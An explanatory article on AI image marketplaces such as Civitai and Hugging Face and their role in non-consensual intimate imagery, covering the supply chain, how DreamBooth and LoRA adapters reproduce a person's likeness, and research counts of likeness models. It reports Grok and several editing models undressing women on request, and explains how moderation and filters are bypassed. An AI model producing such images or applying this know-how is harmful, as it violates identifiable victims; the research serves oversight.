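# Marketplaces for AI-generated images and the non-consensual misuse of generative models

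## What are these marketplaces, and what abuse do they enable?

Marketplaces for AI-generated images are websites where people publish, download, sell and run image generators, the AI models that turn a written description into a picture. Two of the best known are Civitai, which specialises in images and video, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) treat these sites as a new form of user-generated content platform, where users upload AI systems and datasets that others can download, query or build upon. Artists use the sites to find a drawing style, and companies use them to find a model to put into a product. The same files and services also let someone make a sexual picture of a classmate, a former partner or a politician without that person's consent.

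Such pictures are hard to police with the methods social networks use. Deleting an abusive photograph deals only with that photograph. A model, as Gorwa and Veale stress, is a tool, and anyone with a copy can use it to make new pictures quickly and cheaply. It does not have to be built for abuse, since people can download a general-purpose model and adapt it.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
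|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone made or shared without that person's consent; "AI-generated NCII" when a model made them | A pupil turns a classmate's yearbook photo into a fake nude |
| Deepfake | Realistic synthetic media showing an identifiable real person, whether sexual or not | A fake photograph of two presidents embracing |
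| Base model | A general image generator that others adapt | Stable Diffusion, Flux |
| Open-weight model | A model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer, beyond the developer's control | Stable Diffusion; the models behind ChatGPT, by contrast, stay on the company's servers |
| Adapter (LoRA) | A small file that teaches a base model a new person, style or subject | A file that makes a base model paint in watercolour |
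| Image-editing model | A model that alters a supplied photograph according to a written instruction | Turning a grey sky blue in a holiday snap |
| Model repository | A site where users upload and download models and adapters | Civitai, Hugging Face |
| Hosted tool | A web page that runs a model for the visitor | A page that colours old family photographs; Hugging Face calls its own "Spaces" |
| Nudify app | An app, site or chat bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image | DeepNude, a program of 2019 that its makers withdrew |

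### Adult content and NCII

AI-generated sexual imagery is NCII when it shows a real, identifiable person who has not agreed to the particular act. This excludes pictures of invented adults, as well as images sold by a performer who consented to them and trained an adapter on her own photographs. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) counts making an image, sharing it and threatening to do either for money as separate abuses. By that standard, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague has wronged her even if he shows it to no one. The paper also reports that campaigners reject the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy. Children cannot consent, so sexual imagery of a child is always child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

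Platforms mostly label content "not safe for work" (NSFW) or "safe for work" (SFW), but these labels do not show whether it involves a real person. An adapter that reproduces an actress's face may contain nothing sexual and carry an SFW label, yet a user can load it into a model that generates nudes. An NSFW model, meanwhile, may generate only fictional characters. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers found that Civitai predominantly hosted NSFW models and datasets. This finding measures how much adult material the site carried, but not how much of that material involved real people.

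Payment processors have tended to press marketplaces to restrict pornography and models of real people together. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities in a single announcement. The restrictions affected users making pornography of wholly fictional adults as well as those cloning a singer's face.

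### The supply chain

A fake nude usually involves several businesses, most of which sell products other than fake nudes. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred reports, articles, laws and technical documents to sort the technologies involved into eleven categories, from training datasets to payment processors.

The first party involved is the base-model developer, which trains a general image generator on huge collections of pictures. Researchers have found pornography, NCII and known CSAM in some widely used collections, such as LAION-5B, so a base model may have learned to produce sexual images before anyone adapts it. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, offers customers a licence to host its models themselves or access to them through its own online platform. The developer cannot see what people do with copies they download and run on their own computers.

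Repositories store the models, make them searchable and often run them too. Civitai makes money mainly by selling computing time, which users buy with an on-site currency called Buzz. Hugging Face sells cloud services to companies.

Many of the adapter makers who supply the specialised files are hobbyists, but Civitai has paid some of them. The company announced in its *Creator Compensation* post that a quarter of all Buzz spent on its image generator would go to the creators of the models and adapters used. Under an early scheme for about 50 people, Civitai bought Buzz back at an effective 70 cents per thousand. It later opened payment to thousands of creators through a monthly pool. In Civitai's worked example, a member who banks 2% of that month's Buzz receives $700 from a $35,000 pool. Under each scheme, makers earn more when more people use their files.

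Operators of hosted tools and nudify apps give users a simple interface to a model and charge for the images. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, valued the nudify economy at more than $36 million, according to Ding and colleagues. Its reporters also examined 85 nudify sites and found many using the same services as ordinary small online shops. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account.

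The operators rely on app stores, search engines and advertising to find customers. The investigative outlet Bellingcat reported that Apple's and Google's stores both carried an app promoted at the top of a large deepfake site. Journalists at 404 Media and Indicator documented thousands of nudify advertisements on Instagram. Stores generally take a commission on digital purchases and social networks charge for advertisements, so both can profit from the trade. Ding and colleagues do not estimate how much either earns from it.

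Payment firms collect a fee on each transaction. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states complained in a letter to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others that sellers of deepfake NCII tools displayed the firms' logos on their pages. The firms earn little from any one sale, but they have considerable power over sellers because they can stop processing their payments. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025.

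The user pays and supplies the photograph, often one from a social media profile. If the resulting image is shared, it spreads through ordinary channels. In a 2024 Center for Democracy & Technology survey, school students and teachers most often named social media posts and adult sites, along with direct messages, texts and email. There are also dedicated deepfake sites. The most notorious, Mr.DeepFakes, had over 650,000 users and was also a forum where people learned to make deepfakes and commissioned them from one another. It closed in May 2025 after a service provider, which it did not name, permanently withdrew its service.

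### From face swaps to single photographs

Code-sharing sites such as SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008) came before AI marketplaces. Algorithmia, founded in Seattle in 2013, was an early attempt to build a business around sharing AI. According to Gorwa and Veale, developers uploaded algorithms to the site, and the company took a transaction fee whenever a customer ran one.

The abuse came to public attention in December 2017, when Reddit users began using face-swapping software to put famous women's faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers by the time Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many subscribers moved to the website Mr.DeepFakes. This early software took skill to use, and its results were uneven. DeepNude, released in 2019, took much less skill because it automatically turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. It had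 over 95,000 active users and could not produce images of men, because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. They withdrew it under public pressure, but its code soon appeared on GitHub.

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, changed the scale of the problem. It was far more capable than the face-swappers and could draw nearly anything, and anyone could download it. According to Flowith's *Civitai* (2026), a software vendor's admiring history, people who adapted the model at first had no obvious place to put their work, which was scattered across Google Drives, chat servers and personal websites. Justin Maier launched Civitai in late 2022 to gather it in one place. In 2023 the site added bounties, which are public requests that offer payment for a model, adapter or image. Users could request likenesses of real people.

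Training an adapter to reproduce someone's face takes a set of pictures and some time. Image-editing models skip that step and need only one photograph and a sentence of instruction. In December 2025, users of X had the chatbot Grok digitally undress women and girls in replies to their posts. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, followed the account for 24 hours and found that it generated about 6,700 images an hour. X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, but journalists found that free users could still use the same capabilities on Grok's website and mobile app.

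Grok is a closed model, and in that episode one corporate group owned the model, the tool and the platform where the images appeared, so nobody needed a repository. Ding and colleagues also cite reporting by *WIRED* that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to replace women's clothes with bikinis in photographs. A company can change a closed model for everyone at once, but it can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The repositories therefore remain central, even though they are no longer the only source.

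### Civitai

Maier's company is based in Boise, Idaho. It grew from 100,000 registered users in January 2023 to 3 million that November, and by April 2024 it was drawing about 23 million visits a month. Its outside funding was a modest $5.1 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML, which ran image generation for the site, imposed its own filter on the results and then ended the relationship in December 2023 over images that might have been CSAM.

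In its transparency report for 2024, Civitai disclosed that it had 22 staff, income of about $2.1 million and costs of about $5.3 million. Four-fifths of the income came from generating images and videos on the site, and most of the rest came from training adapters there. Advertising brought in under $25,000.

Users downloaded files 291 million times that year. They made about 600 million images or videos on the site but published only about 40 million images, so studies of the public galleries cover only a small, self-selected part of the output.

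Civitai's card processor cut it off in May 2025, and from the 23rd users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency, or start memberships by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. Days later, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company banned models of real people, citing payment firms and new laws. Civitai then divided Buzz by colour, so that Buzz for SFW work could not pay for adult images. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, a buyer's guide, says the whole site split in April 2026, with SFW material staying at the old address and adult material moving to a second one. The guide is a weak source for such a large change, but the company's November 2026 change notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, mention the second address.

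Those notes also show that much of Civitai is a hobby site. They describe a two-week team race and a voting game whose points convert into Buzz. From the start, much of the site's appeal was that users could find an adapter for a particular art style without searching through strangers' file folders.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a far larger company, and images are only part of its business. It is based in New York and has attracted more than 18 million users since 2016. According to NVIDIA, the chipmaker that agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, these users share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies use the site to find, test and deploy AI. Hugging Face also built a language model with more than a thousand researchers. Its income comes mainly from cloud services, with companies paying for private versions of the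 platform and for machines to run their models on (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*).

Model marketplaces were slow to adopt content rules. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered a text model trained on hateful forum posts when a researcher uploaded it in 2022. The company's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay up with more warnings and fewer easy ways to run it, but staff eventually blocked it altogether. Three years later, users re-uploaded thousands of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

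NVIDIA's price for Hugging Face is $12.93 billion, nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion, which *Hugging Face Exploring Potential Sale Deal* (Free Press Journal, 2026) attributes to the data firm PitchBook. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Reuters reporting cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). In early December, NVIDIA still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

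## How does a general image model become a tool for depicting one person?

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) catalogued more than 230,000 models and adapters that users had published on Civitai by January 2025. About 4% were complete models and 94% were adapters, which work only when loaded alongside a base model. The base model can already generate images of people in general, and a likeness adapter lets it depict one particular person.

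### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion and Flux are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, mix in random noise resembling the static on an untuned television, and have the network estimate what they added. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, gives the standard recipe for the noisy picture:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

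Here x is the clean picture, ε is the noise, t is the noise level, and α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level rises. When α_t is 0.25, for example, the network receives the picture at 50% strength mixed with noise at 87% strength. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its estimates are close to the noise that the developers added. Flux uses a variant in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture, but it also refines the picture gradually.

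To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise to remove, the software removes a little of it, and these steps repeat until a clear picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even with the same prompt (the user's written description).

The prompt steers every step. A separate network called a text encoder first turns the words into lists of numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the research behind Stable Diffusion, describes feeding those numbers into the image network through cross-attention, which compares each region of the unfinished picture with each word and gives more weight to the words that matter there. If the prompt mentions a beach, the lower part of the noise tends to turn into sand.

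Rombach and colleagues also greatly reduced the computation that diffusion models need. Earlier models worked on every pixel, and the most powerful took 150 to 1,000 days of processor time to train. The new method compresses the picture, removes noise from the compressed version, and then expands the result. Based on the dimensions Greenberg gives, Flux compresses a picture 1,024 pixels square from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000, a twelfth as many. Reductions like this helped make it possible to generate images on a home computer.

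An image model learns to match words to images by training on captioned pictures. After seeing many pictures of dogs, it can draw a dog, and after seeing enough of a film star, it can often draw her from her name. Few if any of the training pictures are captioned with a given private person's name, so typing that name produces a picture of a stranger.

A detailed description is not enough to make a general image model depict a specific person, because many different faces fit the same description. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this limit with an alarm clock. The researchers gave DALL-E 2 and Imagen, two leading generators of the time, a careful description of a retro yellow clock with a white face and a large yellow number three. Even after several rounds of rewording, none of the retro yellow clocks they got matched the original.

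### DreamBooth

Ruiz and colleagues at Google and Boston University got around the limit by teaching the model a new word. They took three to five photographs of a subject, such as someone's dog, and labelled them with a rare string of characters followed by the word "dog". They then trained the model a little further on these photographs, until the rare string produced images of that particular dog.

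The ordinary word lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs in general. DreamBooth could therefore show a subject from angles that no photograph covered. Given four frontal pictures of a cat, it drew the same cat from behind. A fake nude from a personalised model is made the same way. The photographs supply the face, and the model makes up the rest from the bodies in its training data. The picture therefore reveals nothing about the victim's real body, although people who see it may not realise that.

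As a side effect of further training on pictures of one dog, the model produced that dog whenever a prompt asked for any dog. The researchers corrected this by also training it on pictures of ordinary dogs that it had generated earlier.

DreamBooth tested its method on 21 objects and nine pets, but no people. In one comparison, 72 participants viewed its pictures alongside those from a rival technique, which learned a new word but left the image model unchanged. They judged DreamBooth's picture the better match to the real subject in 68% of comparisons and the rival's in 22%. The paper's short note on social impact acknowledges that malicious people might use such pictures to mislead viewers, but does not mention sexual images.

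Outside developers soon adapted DreamBooth to Stable Diffusion and released the code for free. Few hobbyists could use it at first, because retraining the whole network took more graphics memory than most of them could afford. Each subject also required a separate full copy of the model.

### Low-rank adaptation

A remedy already existed in research on language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. A neural network keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary retraining may change every number in them. Hu and colleagues suspected that the change needed for any one task was much simpler than the grid itself. They left the original matrix alone and trained only the change, written as the product of two thin matrices:

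W′ = W + BA

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | The base model's original matrix, with d rows and k columns; training leaves it untouched |
| B | A tall, thin matrix with d rows and r columns |
| A | A short, wide matrix with r rows and k columns |
| BA | The product of B and A, a matrix the same size as W that holds the change |
| r | The rank: how many independent patterns make up the change, a number far smaller than d or k |
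| W′ | The adapted matrix that the model uses to make pictures |

The adapter file contains only B and A, which are much smaller than the matrix they adjust. Flux's developer had released no technical documentation, but Greenberg worked out from the published code that the model represents each small piece of text or image as 3,072 numbers. A matrix that turns one such list into another has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 parameters. At rank 16, B and A each have 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 parameters, for a total of 98,304, or about 1% of the original. The product BA still adjusts all 9.4 million entries, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. Judging by the thousands of likeness adapters in circulation, roughly that many parameters per matrix is enough to reproduce a person's face.

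The file gets even smaller if the maker adapts only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues did this with the language model GPT-3, cutting the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions would take up 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

Because the formula is a sum, subtracting BA restores the original model, and adding a different BA gives it a different subject. A user can also save W′ itself, which makes the adapter part of a complete model, so there is no separate adapter file for a moderator to find.

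### What it takes to make an adapter

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the survey that found almost 35,000 downloadable likeness models, reported that making an adapter could take as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. Expensive consumer gaming computers have that much graphics memory, though ordinary laptops do not.

Hawkins and colleagues collected these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials, and did not train a likeness model to check them. The 15-minute figure, for instance, comes from a video advertising how fast the process could be. The figures are best read as a lower limit, and some of the most popular models reportedly used about 200 images. Expertise had also become less of an obstacle. Wagner and Cetinic attribute this to programs with buttons and menus, which let people personalise models without advanced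 technical skill.

Users no longer need their own hardware to train an adapter. Civitai was already selling adapter training on its own servers in 2024. For *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) used a commercial online service to train adapters for two newer base models, FLUX2 and Ideogram 4. The larger change since the survey is the spread of image-editing models, which need no adapter.

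### Why adapters are hard to govern

People can use a likeness adapter without seeing the photographs it was trained on. The file is small enough to share easily, and a copy works as well as the original, so the likeness models that Civitai banned could reappear on Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported. Wagner and Cetinic point out that a ban also does not remove the copies that people have saved on their own machines or exchange in private channels.

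Moderators have trouble classifying a likeness adapter. Gorwa and Veale observe that AI systems can "contain" content as well as being tools. The adapter file stores one person's appearance, much as a photograph does, but a moderator who opens it finds only numbers. The same file can produce a birthday card or a fake nude, depending on the prompt.

It also depends on what else that person loads. Since each adapter is an addition to the same base, a user can apply two at once:

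W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

*Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) describes a virtual fitting room in which one adapter supplies a character and another supplies the clothing. The software can alternate between them as it removes the noise, or use both at every step and average their guidance. Neither adapter needs retraining, and the people who made them don't need to know each other.

A user can also change W. Many of the complete models on Civitai are modified versions of a few Stable Diffusion releases, so an adapter made for one can often work with others based on the same release. An innocuous adapter of an actress's face can therefore work in a model that generates nudes. If that model's maker advertises it only for depicting invented adults, which is legal in many countries, a moderator who checks each upload separately may find nothing wrong with either.

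Before the 2025 ban, Civitai's policy focused on what visitors could see on the site, so a likeness model with tame sample pictures did not strictly break it, as Hawkins and colleagues noted.

Separately trained adapters can conflict when they all contribute equally to a picture, more so as their number grows, according to *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025). Ren and colleagues saw likeness fall markedly when they used several people's adapters to make one group picture. These limits offer little protection to a single victim, since a fake of one person needs only one likeness adapter.

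A more useful limit is that an adapter works only with the family of models it was trained for. Users who move to a new base model have to retrain their adapters. But old base models stay in circulation, and old adapters still work with them. Newer technology may also remove this limit. Phota Labs, where Ren and colleagues work, sells a system that trains a profile of a person once and then uses it with several image models, including closed ones.

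### Editing a single photograph

Image-editing models take their subject from a supplied picture. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe one made by Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux. In their notation, the model learns

p(x | y, c)

The model estimates the probability of a finished picture x, given a supplied picture y and a written instruction c. The software compresses the supplied picture into the same kind of units the model uses for the new picture and places the two sets side by side, so the model can refer to the supplied picture throughout as it removes noise from the new one.

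The developers trained the model in advance on millions of examples, each linking a picture and an instruction to a result, so the user doesn't have to train anything. The model's parameters stay the same whoever is in the photograph. In one demonstration, the researchers supplied a photograph of a woman with an object covering part of her face. The model removed the object, moved her to a street in Freiburg and then added snow, and she remained recognisably the same woman. Each picture took three to five seconds to generate.

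Open-weight models such as Qwen-Image, which people can download, soon offered similar abilities. In the comparisons in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), only Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX.1 Kontext preserved details as fine as strands of hair when changing a subject's pose.

Training a model on a person can give a better likeness than working from a photograph. Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 300 people, using face-recognition software that scores a perfect match as 1. Trained adapters generally strengthened the resemblance in newly generated scenes, but often reduced picture quality. Likeness also fell when the researchers edited the same picture repeatedly. With OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the average score dropped from about 0.71 at the first step to 0.53 after four edits. Phota Labs' ranking of the products deserves some caution because the company sells the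 method that ranked first. The decline over repeated edits is easier to accept, because each edit starts from the errors of the last.

These weaknesses matter less for the most common kind of abuse. Ren and colleagues explain that a local edit, such as a new hairstyle, can keep most of the face from the original photograph. Changing someone's clothes is also a local edit, so the model does not have to reconstruct her face from a new angle. An imperfect likeness can still humiliate her if people recognise her.

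Editing models widen the group of people at risk. Training an adapter takes effort, so it makes most sense for a face that many users want. Even so, the practice had spread beyond famous people by 2025, when Hawkins and colleagues found a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. With an editing model, depicting a classmate who has a photo online takes no more work than depicting a film star.

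Editing models also leave repositories with less to remove. A likeness adapter usually carries a name or a recognisable sample picture, so moderators can search for it. An editing model has no connection with the victim until a user supplies her photograph, so a ban on models of real people does not cover it. The same model can restore old family pictures and change the background of product shots. Yet seven of nine prominent editing models on Hugging Face undressed an AI-generated woman on request, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026).

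### Company servers and home computers

Whether anyone can stop such a request depends largely on where the model runs. A closed model such as GPT-Image-2 runs on a company's server, which receives the user's prompt and photograph. The company can reject them before generation, check the finished picture before showing it, and close the account of someone who keeps trying. The user has no access to the program that does the checking.

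An open-weight model on a home computer has no such intermediary. The filter is typically separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs. The model can work without it, and whoever controls the computer can choose not to run it. Hawkins and colleagues give this as the reason filters are often ineffective for open models.

| Where the model runs | Who can check prompts, photographs and results | Can users add a likeness adapter? |
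|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's server | The developer | No, because users cannot reach the parameters |
| Open-weight model on a hosted tool | Whoever operates the tool | Only if the operator allows it |
| Open-weight model on the user's computer | Only the user | Yes |

Hosting a model on a server lets the operator control what it produces, but doesn't guarantee that the operator will. Nudify apps also run models on servers, and their operators don't want to filter out the images that customers pay for. Grok was running on company servers when it digitally undressed women in images at users' request in December 2025.

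Developers can also try to train the model itself to refuse, as Batifol and colleagues report doing for NCII and CSAM. Users cannot simply leave out this protection as they can a separate filter, but they can train the model further. Hawkins and colleagues consider it difficult for developers of open models to prevent deepfakes completely, because further training is so effective.

Local use also hides the scale of the abuse, because nobody can count the pictures people make on their own computers the way a company can count requests to a model it runs. Researchers have had to rely on what the repositories show, mainly the number of likeness models and how often people download them.

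## How many models of real people do the repositories hold?

In January 2025, Civitai held about 34,000 models built to depict particular real people, roughly one in seven of the models on the site. It banned such models four months later. Researchers found only about 200 on Hugging Face, though they searched it less thoroughly. Later counts used very different methods, so they can't show how far the total has fallen since the ban.

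### Tags, flags and hand labels

Two research teams separately counted Civitai's models of real people and reached similar totals. Hawkins and colleagues searched the site's public catalogue for models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439. An initial check showed that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic images of an identifiable person, usually named in the title. Wagner and Cetinic catalogued the whole site and found that 33,804 of its 221,304 adapters, or 15.27%, carried Civitai's "person of interest" flag.

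The totals are close, but the two lists may not contain the same models. The "Celebrity" list covers every format, and 80% of its models are LoRA adapters, while the flagged list covers only adapters.

The count depends heavily on the method. An earlier study, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), collected the records of 87,042 models and about 2.7 million images that users had published by 15 December 2023. It used ChatGPT to help sort the 500 most popular model tags into themes. The deepfake theme included 35 tags, among them "celebrity", "real person" and "realism", and covered 20,490 models (23.54%). Civitai's own flag for models of real people marked only 13,516 of the 87,042 (15.53%). The gap probably comes from tags such as "realism", which can describe any adapter that makes pictures look more like photographs, so the flag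 is the better guide.

Tags were even less reliable for images. Identifying deepfakes by tags such as "realistic" put their share at a third of the published images. When the researchers instead counted images made with a flagged model, the share dropped to 5.46%, or 149,227 images.

Reading each entry by hand avoids much of this confusion, but it limits how many models a team can cover. Hawkins and colleagues read entries by hand for two families of base model, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the title. They then excluded the developers' own releases and models with fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face. On Civitai, they kept only LoRA adapters.

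That left 15,349 models. The researchers read the titles and descriptions, and looked up any names on Google. A model named after a film character counted if its sample pictures looked like photographs, since it would reproduce the actor, but not if they were cartoons. They labelled 2,083 as deepfake models, 96% of them depicting women. (Their separate counts for the two families add up to 2,081.)

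| Deepfake models in the hand-labelled sample | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) |
| Flux variants | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) |

The 2,083 are not a rival estimate to the 34,439. Most of the "Celebrity" models fell outside the sample because of their names, formats or low download counts. Each method answers a slightly different question:

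| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One tag chosen by the uploader | 34,439 "Celebrity" models (Hawkins and colleagues) | Uploaders can omit the tag or use it wrongly |
| A theme built from many tags | 20,490 models in December 2023 (Wei and colleagues) | Includes models that depict nobody in particular |
| Civitai's own flag | 13,516 models in December 2023 (Wei and colleagues); 33,804 adapters in January 2025 (Wagner and Cetinic) | Depends on Civitai applying the flag consistently |
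| Hand labels | 2,083 of 15,349 models (Hawkins and colleagues) | Covers only better-used models with certain names |

These figures count models rather than people, and a popular actress may have dozens of models. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract names from the descriptions of flagged models, and it found 8,297 different names in 10,170 of the descriptions. Some of the names belonged to fictional characters such as Hermione Granger.

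Wagner and Cetinic used a stricter filter. They asked three language models who each adapter depicted, and kept an answer only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. After merging duplicates and removing fictional characters, they were left with 8,243 people. That is slightly fewer than Wei and colleagues' total, from a much larger catalogue, so the count reflects the filter more than the number of victims. A language model can recognise only people with a public record, so the list would have left out an adapter of someone's former partner, even if Civitai had flagged it.

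### Growth before the ban

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the number of models that Civitai flagged as depicting real people rose by a factor of two and a half, while their share of the catalogue stayed at about 15%. If the flag meant the same thing on both dates, models of real people became more numerous because Civitai as a whole was growing at about the same rate.

Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024 with the release of Flux and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the hand-labelled sample, the deepfake share of new Flux adapters on Civitai climbed steadily to 44.3% in December. By then people had downloaded the sample's Flux deepfake adapters about 722,000 times from Civitai and its Stable Diffusion ones about 759,000 times, although Stable Diffusion had been available for more than two years.

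The 44.3% appears to cover only adapters that had "Flux" in the title and had passed 250 downloads, not everything that people made with Flux. An adapter uploaded in December had just a few weeks to reach that threshold, so the figure describes adapters that became popular quickly. It is still good evidence that copying real people was a leading use of the new model among Civitai's users.

### Who uploaded them, and how popular they were

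Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded all 34,439 "Celebrity" models, an average of 12 each. Half of these accounts had uploaded one model, and one account had uploaded 975.

Demand was more spread out. The models had 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. The hundred most popular accounted for about 1.4 million, a tenth of the total, and the rest were spread across thousands of others. A platform that removed only models of the best-known people would have left most downloads unaffected.

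The "Celebrity" models had together received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, so tips gave people little motive to make them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines paid requests, a separate source of income.

Compared with the rest of Civitai, models of real people were a niche product. Wei and colleagues compared the average model in each group:

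| Average per model, December 2023 | Flagged as a real person | Not flagged as a real person | Flagged as NSFW | Not flagged as NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 582 | 1,539 | 3,843 | 1,156 |
| Published images made with it | 11 | 28 | 36 | 24 |
| Tips, in Buzz | 7 | 45 | 70 | 37 |

Sexual models were more popular than average, and models of real people were less popular than average. This makes sense because a general nude model is useful to anyone who wants such pictures, whereas a likeness adapter for one streamer mainly interests people who know of her. The low number of published images is weaker evidence of low popularity, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and users had reason to keep them private.

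The people who shared abusive material were nonetheless better connected than other creators. Wei and colleagues mapped who followed whom among 214,218 Civitai users. They then looked at the 26,180 who had shared at least three models or images, and classed as abusive those who had shared at least three NSFW or deepfake items. Among people who shared models, the median abusive creator had 1.5 times as many followers as the median non-abusive creator. Abusive creators also scored 2.6 times as high on betweenness, which measures how often a person links otherwise distant parts of the network. The difference was only 0.3% on PageRank, which gives more weight to followers who are well followed themselves.

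The results show that these creators were an established part of the community, and that Civitai's ordinary social features gave their work an audience. They don't show that making deepfakes gained anyone followers. The main comparison groups people who made pornography of invented characters with people who copied real women, and it covers only a single point in time. People who upload a lot also tend to gain followers, and they are more likely to pass the threshold of three abusive items.

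### How researchers inferred sexual purpose

A likeness model can be used for satire or fan art as well as NCII, so researchers also tried to work out what the models were for. Hawkins and colleagues looked for warning signs in tags, usernames and descriptions. They could not rely on the sample pictures, because Civitai's rules kept sexual images of real people off the site. They also decided against generating images, because that would have meant making deepfakes of people who had not consented.

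Of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, 4,998 (14.5%) were tagged "sexy" and 2,975 (8.6%) had a tag for pornographic performers. Only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Some descriptions were more direct than the tags. One creator wrote that a model of an adult performer leaned towards NSFW pictures because the training photographs were NSFW.

Each of these signs can mislead. A tag for pornographic performers gives the subject's occupation but doesn't establish the uploader's intent. The word "porn" appeared 765 times in the descriptions, sometimes in requests not to make pornography. In the hand-labelled sample, 257 deepfake models (about 12%) also counted as sexual, most of them because the researchers put every model of an adult performer in that category.

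Undercounting is probably the larger error, because Civitai tolerated likeness models with tame public pages, which gave uploaders good reason to keep quiet about their models' intended use. Gorwa and Veale add that users can train a model in ways that hide its intended use, which even a platform with more staff than Civitai might fail to detect. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that moderators still rely heavily on the descriptions, tags and sample images that uploaders provide. Researchers who study metadata depend on the same material.

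Labels also don't capture how people use a model after downloading it. Wei and colleagues found that 88.4% of the NSFW images on Civitai came from models without an NSFW flag. Among the images made only with such models, 42% had a prompt that OpenAI's moderation software classed as NSFW. For the rest, neither the model's flag nor the prompt indicated that the image would be NSFW. These figures do not measure pornography, since NSFW on Civitai can include merely suggestive images, but they do show that the absence of a sexual label is a poor guide to what people make with a model.

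Adapter files sometimes contain better evidence than their public pages do, because training software may save the captions that described the training pictures. Wagner and Cetinic looked for these captions in the 40,000 most downloaded models. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual tag, but many files had no readable captions. The result covers models of every subject, including cartoon characters.

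An image adapter's training records depend largely on the software its maker used. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined 63,288 adapters on a large repository. Only 21% had detailed training records, and another 45% listed little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word (a word that activates what the adapter has learned). A maker who wants to hide something can also falsify the description.

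### Why nobody can count the images

A repository's records show that a model is available, roughly how many times people have downloaded it, and sometimes what its maker intended it for, but not how people use it. One person may download a model and never open it, while another uses it to make thousands of pictures. The 14.9 million downloads are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of deepfakes, and they don't show how many were sexual.

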